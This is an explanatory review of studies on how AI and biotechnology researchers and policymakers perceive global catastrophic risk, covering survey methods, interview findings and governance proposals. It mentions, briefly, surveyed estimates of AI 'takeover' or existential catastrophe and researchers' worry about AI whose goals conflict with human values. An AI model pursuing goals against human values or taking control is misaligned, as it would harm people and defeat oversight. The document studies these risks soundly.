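# How Researchers Perceive Global Catastrophic Risk from Emerging Technologies, and Which Policies They Favour

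## What global catastrophic risk means and how researchers' views of it are studied

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide loss of life and damage to civilisation. Familiar examples are nuclear war, a severe pandemic and the impact of a large asteroid. Emerging technologies are a newer source of such risk. They are still under development, and nobody fully knows their eventual uses and dangers. They include artificial intelligence (AI), engineered organisms, advanced nanotechnology and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The researchers who develop these technologies know the most about how they work. Since the early 1970s, scholars have asked such researchers, on and off, whether their field could cause a disaster and, more recently, what should be done to prevent it.

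### What counts as a catastrophe

The term "global catastrophic risk" has never had an agreed boundary. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) brought it into wide use with *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They excluded disasters that kill 10,000 people or cost $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, and included those that kill 10 million or cost $10 trillion, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. They deliberately left the range in between vague. By the higher threshold, global catastrophes have already happened many times, including the Black Death and both world wars.

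Later studies set very different thresholds for catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, cites a threshold of 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people. Karger and colleagues used 800 million deaths in a forecasting tournament. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, counted more than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic, though a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Percentages from these studies are therefore answers to different questions, and Saeri and colleagues warn that comparing them is difficult.

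Existential risk is the most severe kind of global catastrophic risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the standard definition. It covers any event that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or leave that life in existence but with most of its chances of a good future gone for ever. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would count, even if people survived it. So would a plateau at which humanity survives but never reaches what Bostrom calls technological maturity.

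Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to that last case. They point out that under this definition, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe. They think most people would reject that conclusion, and they want extinction to be studied separately from theories about which futures are valuable. The dispute matters for questionnaires because a researcher may take "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or something much wider, and the wider meaning calls for a higher probability estimate.

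Bostrom worries more about new technology than about natural hazards. Humanity has survived asteroids, eruptions and earthquakes for hundreds of thousands of years, he argues, so they are unlikely to wipe it out in any particular century. There is no such record for advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence, which is also why so much of the evidence on these risks consists of people's judgements.

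### Why researchers' views matter

Researchers often see a danger before anyone else can. In 2024, for example, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all existing life, because such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Researchers also decide which projects to pursue, and governments depend on them for advice about what is technically possible.

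Rules on publication or screening depend on researchers' cooperation, because laboratories and companies have to carry them out, and people who think a rule is pointless can follow it half-heartedly or fight it. For this reason, Nathan and Hyams (2022) argue in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* that the habits and assumptions of research communities are part of governance, alongside legislation.

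The Collingridge dilemma, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge, is that a technology is easiest to steer before its effects are known, and by the time they are known, investment and habit have made it hard to change. In about two decades, DNA synthesis went from a laboratory feat to a global industry that supplies DNA to order, and any new safeguard must now fit the businesses that already exist. Nathan and Hyams conclude that scientists at the early stages of a technology have more influence than they may think. However, when researchers could most easily change course, they do not yet know the technology's effects either.

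### Believing in a risk and measuring it

Risk perception is what a person believes and feels about how likely, severe and controllable a danger is. Risk assessment is a reasoned estimate of the danger's probability and consequences, based on evidence and open to checking. The assessment is fairly firm for asteroids because astronomers can count old craters and track the objects now in orbit. Bostrom and Cirkovic write that no rigorous method gives the probability of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon in the next decade, so analysts rely on analogy and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic see a continuum between these two cases. Most emerging technologies are towards the uncertain end, where assessment and perception are hard to distinguish.

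Even a careful assessment can mislead if it leaves out the chance of its own error. Bostrom makes the point with a calculation that comes down to this:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | analysis sound) × P(analysis sound) + P(disaster | analysis flawed) × P(analysis flawed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment causes a disaster. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that their analysis contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The risk from a mistaken analysis is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the figure the physicists calculated, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

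Surveys of researchers measure perception. Saeri and colleagues write that their own results "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A high average shows that the respondents are worried, but judging how well their worry matches the danger requires separate evidence.

Expertise in a technology is also different from expertise in its risks. A virologist may know how a virus enters a cell but have no special knowledge of how often laboratories have accidents or how well a health ministry would respond. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack practice in prediction and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI. They still think that familiarity with the field puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses.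 That seems right for questions about what machines will soon be able to do, but it is less obvious for questions about extinction. One reason, which Nathan and Hyams (2021) note in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, is that people tend to judge a probability by counting past cases, and nobody can look back on a case in which humanity died out.

### The four instruments

**Questionnaires** put the same questions to many people. Of the four instruments, only questionnaires can give a reasonable picture of how opinion varies across a whole field. Researchers can also track changes over time by repeating the same wording, as Grace and colleagues did in 2016, 2022 and 2023. However, respondents cannot ask what a question means. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as "a typical human", and one expert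 wrote back that they could not say what a typical human was. Most people in that position presumably just pick an answer. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists further weaknesses, including satisficing (giving an answer that is just good enough to get through the form) and social desirability (giving the answer that will look good). Tick-box answers also do not show the respondent's reasoning.

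Researchers use **semi-structured interviews** to learn why people hold their views. The interviewer works from a list of topics but lets the answers shape the next question. For their 2022 study, Nathan and Hyams held fifteen such interviews, each lasting thirty to eighty minutes. They then used thematic analysis: they labelled passages in the transcripts, merged or ranked the labels as they reread, and grouped them into a few recurring themes. This method can reveal assumptions that a questionnaire writer would not have thought to ask about, but not how common those assumptions are. Nathan and Hyams found interviewees through their own contacts and those of people they had already interviewed, and they do not claim that their sample is statistically representative. Two earlier interview studies cited in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were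 smaller, with eight and five participants.

In a **Delphi study**, experts answer questions over several rounds. After each round, they see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group. The exchange also clears up disagreements that come only from reading a definition differently, so those that remain are more likely to be real. The group can still converge on a mistake, so agreement does not prove accuracy. Experts also tire of answering. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020) reports that 80% of first-round participants in its Delphi study returned for the second round, but many of them left questions blank, and the organisers could not tell why. The organisers also suspected that the participants were not typical of the field.

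A **forecasting panel** estimates the probability that particular events will happen by a set date. Its members may be specialists or superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments but usually no special training in the subject. The method's main advantage is that forecasts can eventually be scored against what happened. One common score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, so a forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. This advantage mostly disappears for extinction, because a forecast for the year 2100 cannot be scored for decades, and nobody would be alive to score it if extinction occurred. Organisers can test the panel's skill on short-range questions, but they can only guess whether that skill carries over to unprecedented events.

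### How to read the numbers

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year machines would have a 50% chance of doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Answers could range from 2012, when the poll began, to 5000, so a few very late ones raised the mean but hardly moved the median. Seven people answered "never", and Müller and Bostrom left them out of both figures. The same thing happens with probabilities of catastrophe. If most respondents say 5% and a few say 90%, the mean will be far above what a typical respondent believes.

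A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or form of a question. Grace and colleagues asked when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents estimated the years for fixed probabilities, and the other half estimated the probabilities for fixed years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and their headline date of 2047 depends partly on that choice. Asking about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks made a bigger difference, moving the 50% date to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

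Participation bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had 111 respondents and an estimated response rate of 10%, and acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Researchers can test for some of this bias. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) received 524 responses from the 2,652 authors contacted and found no sign of worrying bias. But such checks can only compare traits that researchers can look up for everyone, such as gender, and not the opinions of people who did not respond.

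The poll by Müller and Bostrom shows how much response rates can affect results. Among people invited from conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% responded, and on average they gave a 24% chance that the long-run effect of machines with such intelligence would be an existential catastrophe. Only 10% of the Greek AI association's members responded, and their average was 6%. The published average for all respondents is 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower it to about 12%.

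### From conference polls to large surveys

The earliest poll on record is Donald Michie's 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Few other polls followed until the 2000s, when conference organisers began to poll their audiences. In an informal 2008 poll, mainly of academics who study global catastrophic risks, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Polls at two AI conferences in 2009 and 2011 had 21 and 35 respondents. Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, and by 2023 Grace and colleagues had answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Forecasting tournaments and Delphi panels followed in the 2020s, including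 Saeri and colleagues' panel of 272 experts in late 2025. Interview studies remained rare. Nathan and Hyams, who published one in 2022, found no concerted effort in the literature on catastrophic risk to describe how researchers see these dangers in their own work.

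## Interviews with AI and biotechnology scientists, and with policymakers

Nathan and Hyams, who study politics at the University of Warwick, held their fifteen interviews to fill that gap. They wanted to know whether changes in the habits of research communities could reduce catastrophic risk, what would hinder those changes, and how official policy interacts with everyday practice in laboratories and companies. A year earlier they had published a study of sixteen policymakers with a very similar design, so the two groups can be compared.

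### The fifteen scientists

About half of the interviewees worked on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual tasks as well as people, and about half on biotechnology involving pathogens. They worked at universities, companies and civil society groups. Four fifths worked in the United States and the rest in the European Union. Two thirds were men. The interviewers judged more than a third to be at the top of their field and half of the others to be very senior.

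The interviewers used purposive sampling, choosing people who were likely to have informative views. They followed chains of contacts (snowball sampling) and also looked for interviewees who would fill gaps in seniority, field, gender, location and policy experience.

Each conversation covered the interviewee's background, the catastrophic risks they saw, how well current governance handles those risks, what might improve it, and who should take the lead. Several interviewees had already published their views and offered an article as a starting point for discussion. In the thematic analysis, the label "scientist neutrality" came to include narrower labels about scientists as engineers and about an urge to create. Hyams, the second author, then checked a draft of the analysis and challenged its coherence.

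The study groups its interview results into four themes: the engineering mindset, self-government, incentives, and norms and persuasion. It seldom reports how many interviewees held a given view.

### The engineering mindset

People with an engineering mindset focus above all on understanding a physical phenomenon, modelling it and building things that work. One AI researcher felt "a lot happier and at ease" when simply "understanding and building stuff". A senior AI researcher found policy boring and distressing, and said he would prefer a world where he "could just not think about that stuff at all". Another, asked only about their background, volunteered that people like them "don't really care too much about the application" and wanted to know what thinking is. An epidemiologist called governance "a thing that needs to happen" but said they did not have much influence in governance circles.

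None of the interviewees denied that governance matters, but Nathan and Hyams conclude that they regard an interest in it as a personal preference, which a good scientist may or may not have. Curiosity about the science then displaces that interest. Nathan and Hyams attribute much of this to feedback. Scientists learn fairly soon from an experiment or a program whether an idea works, while political questions can seem irrational and hard to make progress on.

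The study contrasts this account with earlier ones that describe scientists as lacking something, such as concern or reflection. The difference matters for anyone who wants to change scientists' behaviour. Scientists who do not care about consequences need persuading, but those absorbed in a problem may already agree that consequences matter and still never get round to thinking about them. The study does not establish whether this mindset is an unavoidable result of specialisation or a product of how careers currently reward people.

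The first-person evidence for the mindset comes mainly from the four people just quoted, three of them in AI. In much of the other evidence, scientists describe other scientists, and these descriptions could be accurate but are hearsay. A microbiologist who had moved into policy work said that most scientists "keep their heads down and just do the work". A leading biologist said that some colleagues "generally don't want to be governed". A researcher on artificial life thought that most people advancing AI capabilities would be "against any form of governance of their research".

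### Scientists who see themselves as the exception

Interviewees often sounded exasperated by their colleagues' indifference, implying that they did not share it. The artificial life researcher said that scientists had "a lot of growing up" to do. The microbiologist had tried to warn the scientists who synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, that their work would cause controversy, but felt that they had not understood. Nathan and Hyams call this pattern exceptionalism, meaning that scientists who take a view on ethics or policy present it as something that sets them apart from their peers.

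Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations. Many scientists may care about policy but wrongly believe that their colleagues do not. Alternatively, the interviewees may be right about their colleagues, and the study may have attracted the unusual people who have opinions on governance. They do not choose between these explanations and warn against generalising from either.

The make-up of the sample favours the second explanation. At least five of the fifteen interviewees did governance work or had done it in the past. They included the microbiologist, a scientist at the European Commission, a researcher who combined science with policy advocacy, another who campaigned to reform academic structures, and a biologist who had helped to set up an industry body for safer DNA synthesis. Such people are unusual among scientists, and they have probably noticed this themselves.

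Researchers may also misjudge what their colleagues think, and surveys can test for this. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, what they believed and how many colleagues they thought would agree. They analysed answers from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. A large majority wanted the field to make more use of insights from neighbouring disciplines, but they greatly underestimated how many others wanted the same. AI researchers can therefore hold a majority view while believing they are in the minority. This example concerns research methods, however, and researchers would have to be asked about governance to find out whether they make the same error there.

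Another set of interviews suggests that the self-described exceptions are less exceptional than they think, an explanation that Nathan and Hyams do not consider. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities about the unintended consequences of their work. All 20 said that researchers should consider such consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on the question, and four said they spent none.

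Several also described colleagues who ignored the social effects of their research. One professor complained about machine learning researchers whose attitude was "I am going to focus on algorithms and not worry about social issues". Yet the same professor, whose own research aimed to reduce a social problem, said "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". The harms in these interviews were mostly far below the scale of a global catastrophe, such as fake news and offensive content. Still, what people said about their colleagues differed from what they did themselves, which is a reason to treat exceptionalism as self-presentation as well as a report about the field.

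Scientists have also judged their peers harshly on matters unrelated to catastrophe. *Normative dissonance in science* (2007) is based on answers from 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. On average, they thought other scientists' typical behaviour violated the norms of science more than it followed them. So an interviewee's low opinion of colleagues is weak evidence about those colleagues' attitudes to risk.

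### Collingridge misalignment

The interviewees said more about the dangers of neighbouring fields than about those of their own. A researcher who had watched norms develop around DNA synthesis was "amazed" that no similar norms existed for designing entirely new proteins. Another doubted that the developers of new weapons could recognise which information was dangerous and keep it from spreading.

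Nathan and Hyams call the resulting situation Collingridge misalignment, after the dilemma about steering a technology before its effects are known. At the stage when a technology's direction would be easiest to change, the scientists who could change it ignore the value of their influence, while scientists in adjacent fields take an interest in how the technology should be governed but have no direct influence over it.

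They give two causes. First, very unlikely but enormous dangers confuse people, who tend either to dismiss the subject quickly or to become obsessed with it. Second, scientists with an engineering mindset may treat governance as optional, which gives them a respectable reason to dismiss the subject. When interest is optional, it will be erratic, and there is no reason to expect it from the people who have influence.

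This mechanism is plausible, and a handful of examples support it. There were exceptions, including the artificial life researcher, who worried directly about AI whose goals conflict with human values. Criticism from a neighbouring field does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. The researcher who was amazed about protein design had seen working safeguards elsewhere and knew what was missing. An outsider with that experience may notice a gap that insiders are used to, and has less to lose by pointing it out. The misalignment does harm only if the criticism never reaches people who can act on it, and the interviews contain little evidence about whether it reaches them.

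### The policies they discussed, and who would run them

Despite the supposed indifference of their profession, the interviewees discussed many specific measures in detail. Nathan and Hyams list six:

- new norms for scientific journals on publishing potentially dangerous information;
- encrypted screening of DNA orders, through either a central or a distributed system;
- the pause in funding for gain-of-function research, which began in 2014 and has since ended;
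- certification for companies that synthesise DNA;
- ways to recognise advanced AI systems as legal persons;
- an extension of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to require audit trails for large transfers of data.

The interviewees proposed some of these measures and criticised others, and there is no count of who favoured what, so the list shows only what they discussed. Most of the measures concern biology. The last two are the closest to AI, but neither would limit what a developer may build.

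Most answers about who should govern centred on scientists and companies governing themselves. An AI expert described a tension between giving control to people with expertise and putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". The artificial life researcher said that in AI, "self-governance is the only thing that seems to be happening". The biologist who helped found the DNA synthesis body said that biologists had no great wish to govern themselves, but "we can't get anyone else to govern us". The microbiologist called self-government "really our only option", because only people at the cutting edge know enough to understand the policy problems.

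Several interviewees pointed to the voluntary consortium of DNA synthesis companies as a model, but noted that it covers only about 80% of orders. Its co-founder recalled having to "stare down" people who thought a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who then released it. Interviewees did not expect another conference like Asilomar in 1975, where scientists agreed to limits on their own genetic engineering research. One observed that companies now lead on self-regulation in gene synthesis, whereas academics had led at Asilomar. Another thought the good safety record of such research since then had led biologists to conclude that "there was nothing to worry about".

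The interviewees hardly mentioned the public. When asked whether the people affected by a technology could help to govern it, the artificial life researcher was in favour but said, "I struggle to think about how that could happen technically or politically." Only the scientist at the European Commission used the word "stakeholders" or an equivalent unprompted. The others took self-government to mean government by scientists, with no part for people who might die in an engineered pandemic. Nathan and Hyams call the public's absence significant. It may partly reflect the questions, which were about the governance of research and would lead a scientist to think first of laboratories and regulators.

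### Trust in academic incentives, suspicion of companies

The interviewees usually explained scientists' behaviour in terms of incentives, especially money. A senior microbiologist said that one reason for obeying research ethics rules was "altruistic", because scientists would suffer from an accident with a pathogen like everyone else. Nathan and Hyams point out that this is really self-interest, and they take the choice of word as a sign of how thoroughly people were thinking in terms of incentives. One word is weak evidence for that, but other interviews support their reading. One researcher argued that DNA synthesis companies have a strong reason to be careful, since being linked to the release of a lethal virus would ruin them. Several said that the best problem-solvers avoid policy because technical work pays best. One described a "brain drain" from Washington to California of technically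 skilled people who had become interested in policy and then saw what research jobs paid.

The interviewees mostly trusted the incentives of universities. The senior microbiologist said, "if you don't respect the rules, you won't get the funding". Another interviewee wanted the World Health Organization to guide research with advice from a global community of experts, and thought regulation fails when governments delegate too little to scientists. The preference for regulating companies comes from a single exchange. The interviewer pressed a senior academic, who also had a role in industry, on how to make AI development safer at the research stage. After some hesitation, he answered that "you could regulate big tech". Nathan and Hyams find it telling that he thought of controlling companies before he thought of changing the incentives of academic research.

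The trust in universities looks misplaced given what Do and colleagues heard. Their interviewees named academic pressure to make progress and publish quickly as a main barrier to thinking about consequences. Some relied on institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, to catch harmful projects, but US federal rules forbid those boards to consider a study's effects on society at large. Funders do ask grant applicants about wider impact, but one researcher said that applicants describe it positively because they want the money. A scientist can therefore follow every rule and keep the funding without anyone examining the danger to society, because the rules were written to address other risks.

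The suspicion of companies has better support. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) is based on interviews with researchers inside technology companies. One said that layoffs of AI ethics staff had discouraged them and their colleagues from raising possible harms with managers. Many said that other teams had ignored their advice. Junior staff were especially reluctant to speak up. A footnote to the Warwick study includes, as a hopeful sign, a couple of interviewees who said that younger researchers worry more about catastrophe than older ones. If they are right, the researchers who worry most may also have the least freedom to act on their concerns.

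Only one interviewee in the Warwick study directly blamed academic incentives for increasing catastrophic risk. This person described the problem of information hazards, meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread. In the interviewee's account, a scientist who warns the world about an accessible and destructive technology will draw attention to it. Other academics will then explore it, because "this is what academics do", and each contribution will make the instructions for it more complete.

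Other interviewees accepted that the problem exists but doubted that anyone could do much about it. One said that information was bound to spread when several institutions share a project and reviewers and conference audiences see the results. This interviewee trusted researchers to weigh the benefits and dangers. Another called the publication of the horsepox genome an "eye opening moment" for synthetic biology but thought stricter publishing rules would face practical obstacles, because editors would disagree about which papers were hazardous and authors could take a rejected paper to a less strict journal.

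### Norms and persuasion

Interviewees were less comfortable talking about moral reasons. The biologist who helped found the DNA synthesis body looked for reforms that also served the interests of the people who would have to follow them. Asked whether he had ever simply argued his case, he said, "I'm not trying to convince anybody." When the interviewer replied that something must have convinced him, he agreed and joked that he understood other people's minds better than his own.

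The interviewees also described influences other than self-interest. They expected research culture to change quickly after a disaster such as the September 11 attacks or Covid-19. They also described fashions in research. One wanted to be able to predict what a DNA molecule might do from its sequence alone, which would help with screening DNA orders. The interviewee said few people worked on this because funders preferred "sexier" projects such as new materials, the work was boring, and long-unsolved problems put people off.

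Several interviewees also said that the AI safety community was separate from AI researchers, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a prominent exception. One AI researcher found the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, very interesting, but said that most of its staff were not AI researchers and that only a "small minority" in the field took its concerns seriously.

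A few interviewees mentioned effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do as much good as possible and has come to prioritise catastrophic risk. One thought that its followers were the people who "manage to really stick with this topic" because they organise their work around explicit goals. Another did not identify with the movement but shared its aims. Nathan and Hyams think this may help explain why some scientists consider long-term consequences without a professional duty to do so. The mentions could also reflect how they found their interviewees, since contacts of people who study catastrophic risk are more likely than most scientists to know the movement.

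### What the researchers recommend

Nathan and Hyams expected interviewees to mention Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) when discussing how to change the culture of research, but it did not come up. RRI is a framework, associated mainly with European funders, that asks scientists to anticipate the effects of their work and to involve the public early. An older American approach, ELSI, funds the study of ethical, legal and social implications alongside the science. In practice neither covers catastrophic risk, though both would seem natural places to raise it. Where research policy deals with catastrophic risk at all, it treats it as a security issue.

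Nathan and Hyams infer from the interviewees' silence about these frameworks that scientists see them as imposed by outsiders. The silence is weak evidence for that. Four fifths of the interviewees worked in the United States, where RRI is a less familiar term, so many may not have had it in mind. Their silence about ELSI is harder to explain away, at least for the biologists. Nathan and Hyams also cite other research in which scientists treat ethics requirements as box-ticking, and the people Do and colleagues interviewed described conference ethics statements in much the same way.

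Their main recommendation is to include catastrophic risk in rules that researchers already have an incentive to follow, such as funding bodies' codes. They also suggest making the Collingridge dilemma better known among scientists, examining academic incentives more critically, reviving the role of the scientist who speaks to the public, and reducing the pressure for short-term results in technology development. They want research into what attracts scientists to effective altruism and how researchers switch between technical and ethical ways of thinking.

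The proposal about funders has the best support, because it relies on a means of influence that the interviewees said works, and because current funding rules leave society-wide harm largely unexamined. The call to scrutinise academic incentives goes against what most interviewees thought. Their disagreement doesn't refute it, since people inside a system may be poor judges of its effects, but the recommendation rests on the paper's reasoning and not on the scientists' views. The study did not test whether any of these changes would alter research decisions.

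### Sixteen policymakers

The earlier study by Nathan and Hyams draws on interviews with sixteen people with roles in AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for civil society groups or companies. The interviewers defined governance broadly to include private bodies. The interviews, held from late 2019 through 2020, covered dangers over the next 50 to 100 years, current governance, obstacles to improving it, and the role of the public. Nathan and Hyams again found four themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

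Many interviewees were sceptical of existing governance. In early 2020, a health security official at the United Nations said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An author of AI policy was not sure what the response to an international AI crisis would be. In late 2019, before Covid-19, a senior government adviser recalled that the United States had rethought homeland security only after September 11, and feared that the world would likewise rethink pandemic preparedness only after a disaster. Some interviewees had little patience for such broad judgements and preferred to discuss what they could fix. When asked about future threats in the first days of the Covid-19 crisis, a UK research policy official moved quickly to practical lessons for organising the response.

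Nathan and Hyams use **realism** to mean an awareness of power and its limits. States protect their own citizens first, whatever agreements they have signed. Officials at international bodies respond to their member states' mandates, the news cycle and rival agencies. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because they deal with the health of the whole population rather than discrete events, and that when an emergency comes, people see it as unpredictable and out of the ordinary. One former government researcher put less emphasis on lawmakers' self-interest than on their lack of time, comparing them to "single parents with three jobs". Experience had also made some interviewees wary of grand designs. "No matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work", the health security official said, blaming turf battles and mission creep.

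The theme of **influence** is more hopeful. Interviewees believed that an individual official could achieve a lot, especially by shaping the language of a new issue. One interviewee, who worked to influence legislators, had persuaded a senior congressional staff member that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention, though the member of Congress did not much care. The interviewee and the staff member changed a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to ethics research on the subject. An official with experience at the United Nations said that such opportunities were rare "where political positions have already crystallised". This is close to a political version of the Collingridge dilemma, and the official responded by trying to get involved early.

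Interviewees disagreed about whether the term "global catastrophic risk" helps. One said it scares senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that within a few years people could use the term with a four-star general without sounding like a "doomsday prepper".

Interviewees were most optimistic about governance outside government: professional codes, technical standards, funders, investors, and bodies that would connect scientists with regulators. The head of a non-governmental organisation wanted to reward scientists for solving policy problems, because careers in universities and companies give them little reason to work on matters such as biosafety policy. Another interviewee considered local rules weak because they may only encourage businesses to move somewhere without them.

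Nathan and Hyams use these themes to distinguish two kinds of failure. Officials neglect some risks almost by accident, because they are overstretched and have no familiar concept for them. Better language, dedicated staff and persistent individuals can help with that. Other failures come from economic rivalry, military competition and the electoral cycle, and the interviewees offered no opportunities for reform there. Most of the reforms that excited them would take place in organisations other than their own. They also did not suggest, unprompted, new public institutions such as a commissioner for future generations, though scholars of catastrophic risk often propose them.

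### Where the two groups agree, and where each waits for the other

Scientists and policymakers both thought that governments act after disasters, and both used September 11 as an example. Both groups attributed a good deal of behaviour to incentives and believed that many scientists would rather stay out of policy. A former government researcher said that "a lot of scientists don't want to be bothered", and the microbiologist in the other study said almost the same about colleagues who keep their heads down. This agreement gives some support to the claim that scientists have an engineering mindset, because the policymakers had dealt with scientists from the outside. However, their testimony is second-hand, and the former government researcher was talking only about the scientists in the dispute over gain-of-function research.

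The scientists and policymakers disagreed about academic incentives. The scientists mostly thought that the academic system encourages responsible conduct. An expert on biotechnology policy thought that scientists work in systems "in direct conflict with doing better for society", and the head of the non-governmental organisation made a milder version of the same complaint. The findings of Do and colleagues support the policymakers' view.

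Each group also expected a lot from the other. A computer scientist in the 2022 study said that people in the field know somebody will have to build institutions and write laws to control advanced AI, but think that "it's somebody else's job". Many of the policymakers interviewed for the 2021 study doubted that governments could act in time and looked to researchers, companies and funders. Some described officials who defer to technical experts on questions that are not technical, and experts who wrongly assume that their knowledge extends to policy. If scientists commonly assume that officials will set limits on an early-stage technology, and officials commonly assume that scientists know whether limits are needed, then nobody may make the decision.

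Neither group was simply leaving the problem to the other. The biologists who called self-government their only option were accepting responsibility, some of them reluctantly, and several had spent years working on it. The biotechnology policy expert had little more faith in scientists than in governments. Each group seemed to understand its own constraints in detail but to know less about the other's, and so to think the other was freer to act.

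### What fifteen or sixteen interviews can support

A small sample is more useful for finding out which views scientists hold than for estimating how common those views are. If 20% of scientists hold a view, the chance that at least one of fifteen randomly chosen scientists holds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. If only 5% hold it, the chance falls to about 54%. So fifteen interviews will turn up most common views and miss many rare ones. But if eight of fifteen randomly chosen scientists agreed with a statement, the share of the whole field that agrees could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

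These calculations make the two studies look stronger than they are, because neither sample was random. People tend to recommend others who think as they do, so fifteen interviewees from overlapping networks are less varied than fifteen strangers would be. Only seven or eight of the scientists worked on AI. Three people also account for 15 of the roughly 35 passages that Nathan and Hyams attribute to numbered interviewees. The artificial life researcher alone supplied the claim that most AI researchers oppose governance, the remark that AI has only self-governance, the brain drain story and the quoted answer about public involvement.

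The interviews can show that certain ways of thinking exist among senior people, and how those people reason. They show that the engineering mindset exists, since several scientists described it in themselves and gave their reasons. They also show that exceptionalism exists as a way of talking, whatever its cause. Collingridge misalignment is a claim about where interest and influence lie across many fields, and these interviews can only suggest it. To establish it, someone would have to map who works on a technology at an early stage, who tries to govern it, and how much the two groups overlap.

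The policymakers' answers need similar care. Some of the enthusiasm for action outside government came from interviewees who already worked outside it, at non-governmental organisations and companies. Covid-19 also arrived partway through the interviews, and the UK research official agreed that they would have answered the question about future threats differently a year earlier.

Nathan and Hyams submitted the scientists' study in January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday politics. The remark that only a small minority of AI researchers took misaligned AI seriously dates from that period. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* draws on interviews from August and September 2025, in which a later group that included scientists at frontier AI companies was asked about risk and regulatory red lines.

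## Life scientists on dangerous pathogens, DNA synthesis and mirror life

At least three times since 1974, biologists have paused or abandoned their own research because they feared a disaster. They suspended some genetic engineering in 1974 and research on bird flu in 2012, and by 2024 several had given up work towards mirror bacteria. Biologists have argued mostly about how likely an accident is and whether the research is worth the danger. In the United States, the government has increasingly decided these questions for them.

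### Asilomar and the lessons biologists drew from it

In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether a harmless laboratory bacterium could become dangerous once it carried foreign genes. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated hazard. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued guidelines on this basis the following year. The guidelines remained in force in August 2026, when NIH (2026) published a draft policy to replace them, which would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk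 research.

The feared accidents did not happen, and biologists have drawn different lessons from that. *Yeast 2.0*, an account of the project to build a yeast genome from synthetic DNA, likens today's synthetic biologists to the genetic engineers of the 1970s and calls self-regulation "vital" where the law has not caught up. *Regulation of Synthetic Biology* implies that scientists should take part in negotiations over regulation. It describes the talks on synthetic biology under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity as "an exceptionally prolonged version of the Asilomar conference", with few practising synthetic biologists taking part. After almost ten years, the negotiators had still not finished analysing whether synthetic biology counts as a new issue.

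Critics of Asilomar think too many of the participants were scientists. The organisers left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and a small professional group largely decided what risk everyone else would run. One Warwick interviewee worried instead that the good safety record had made colleagues complacent.

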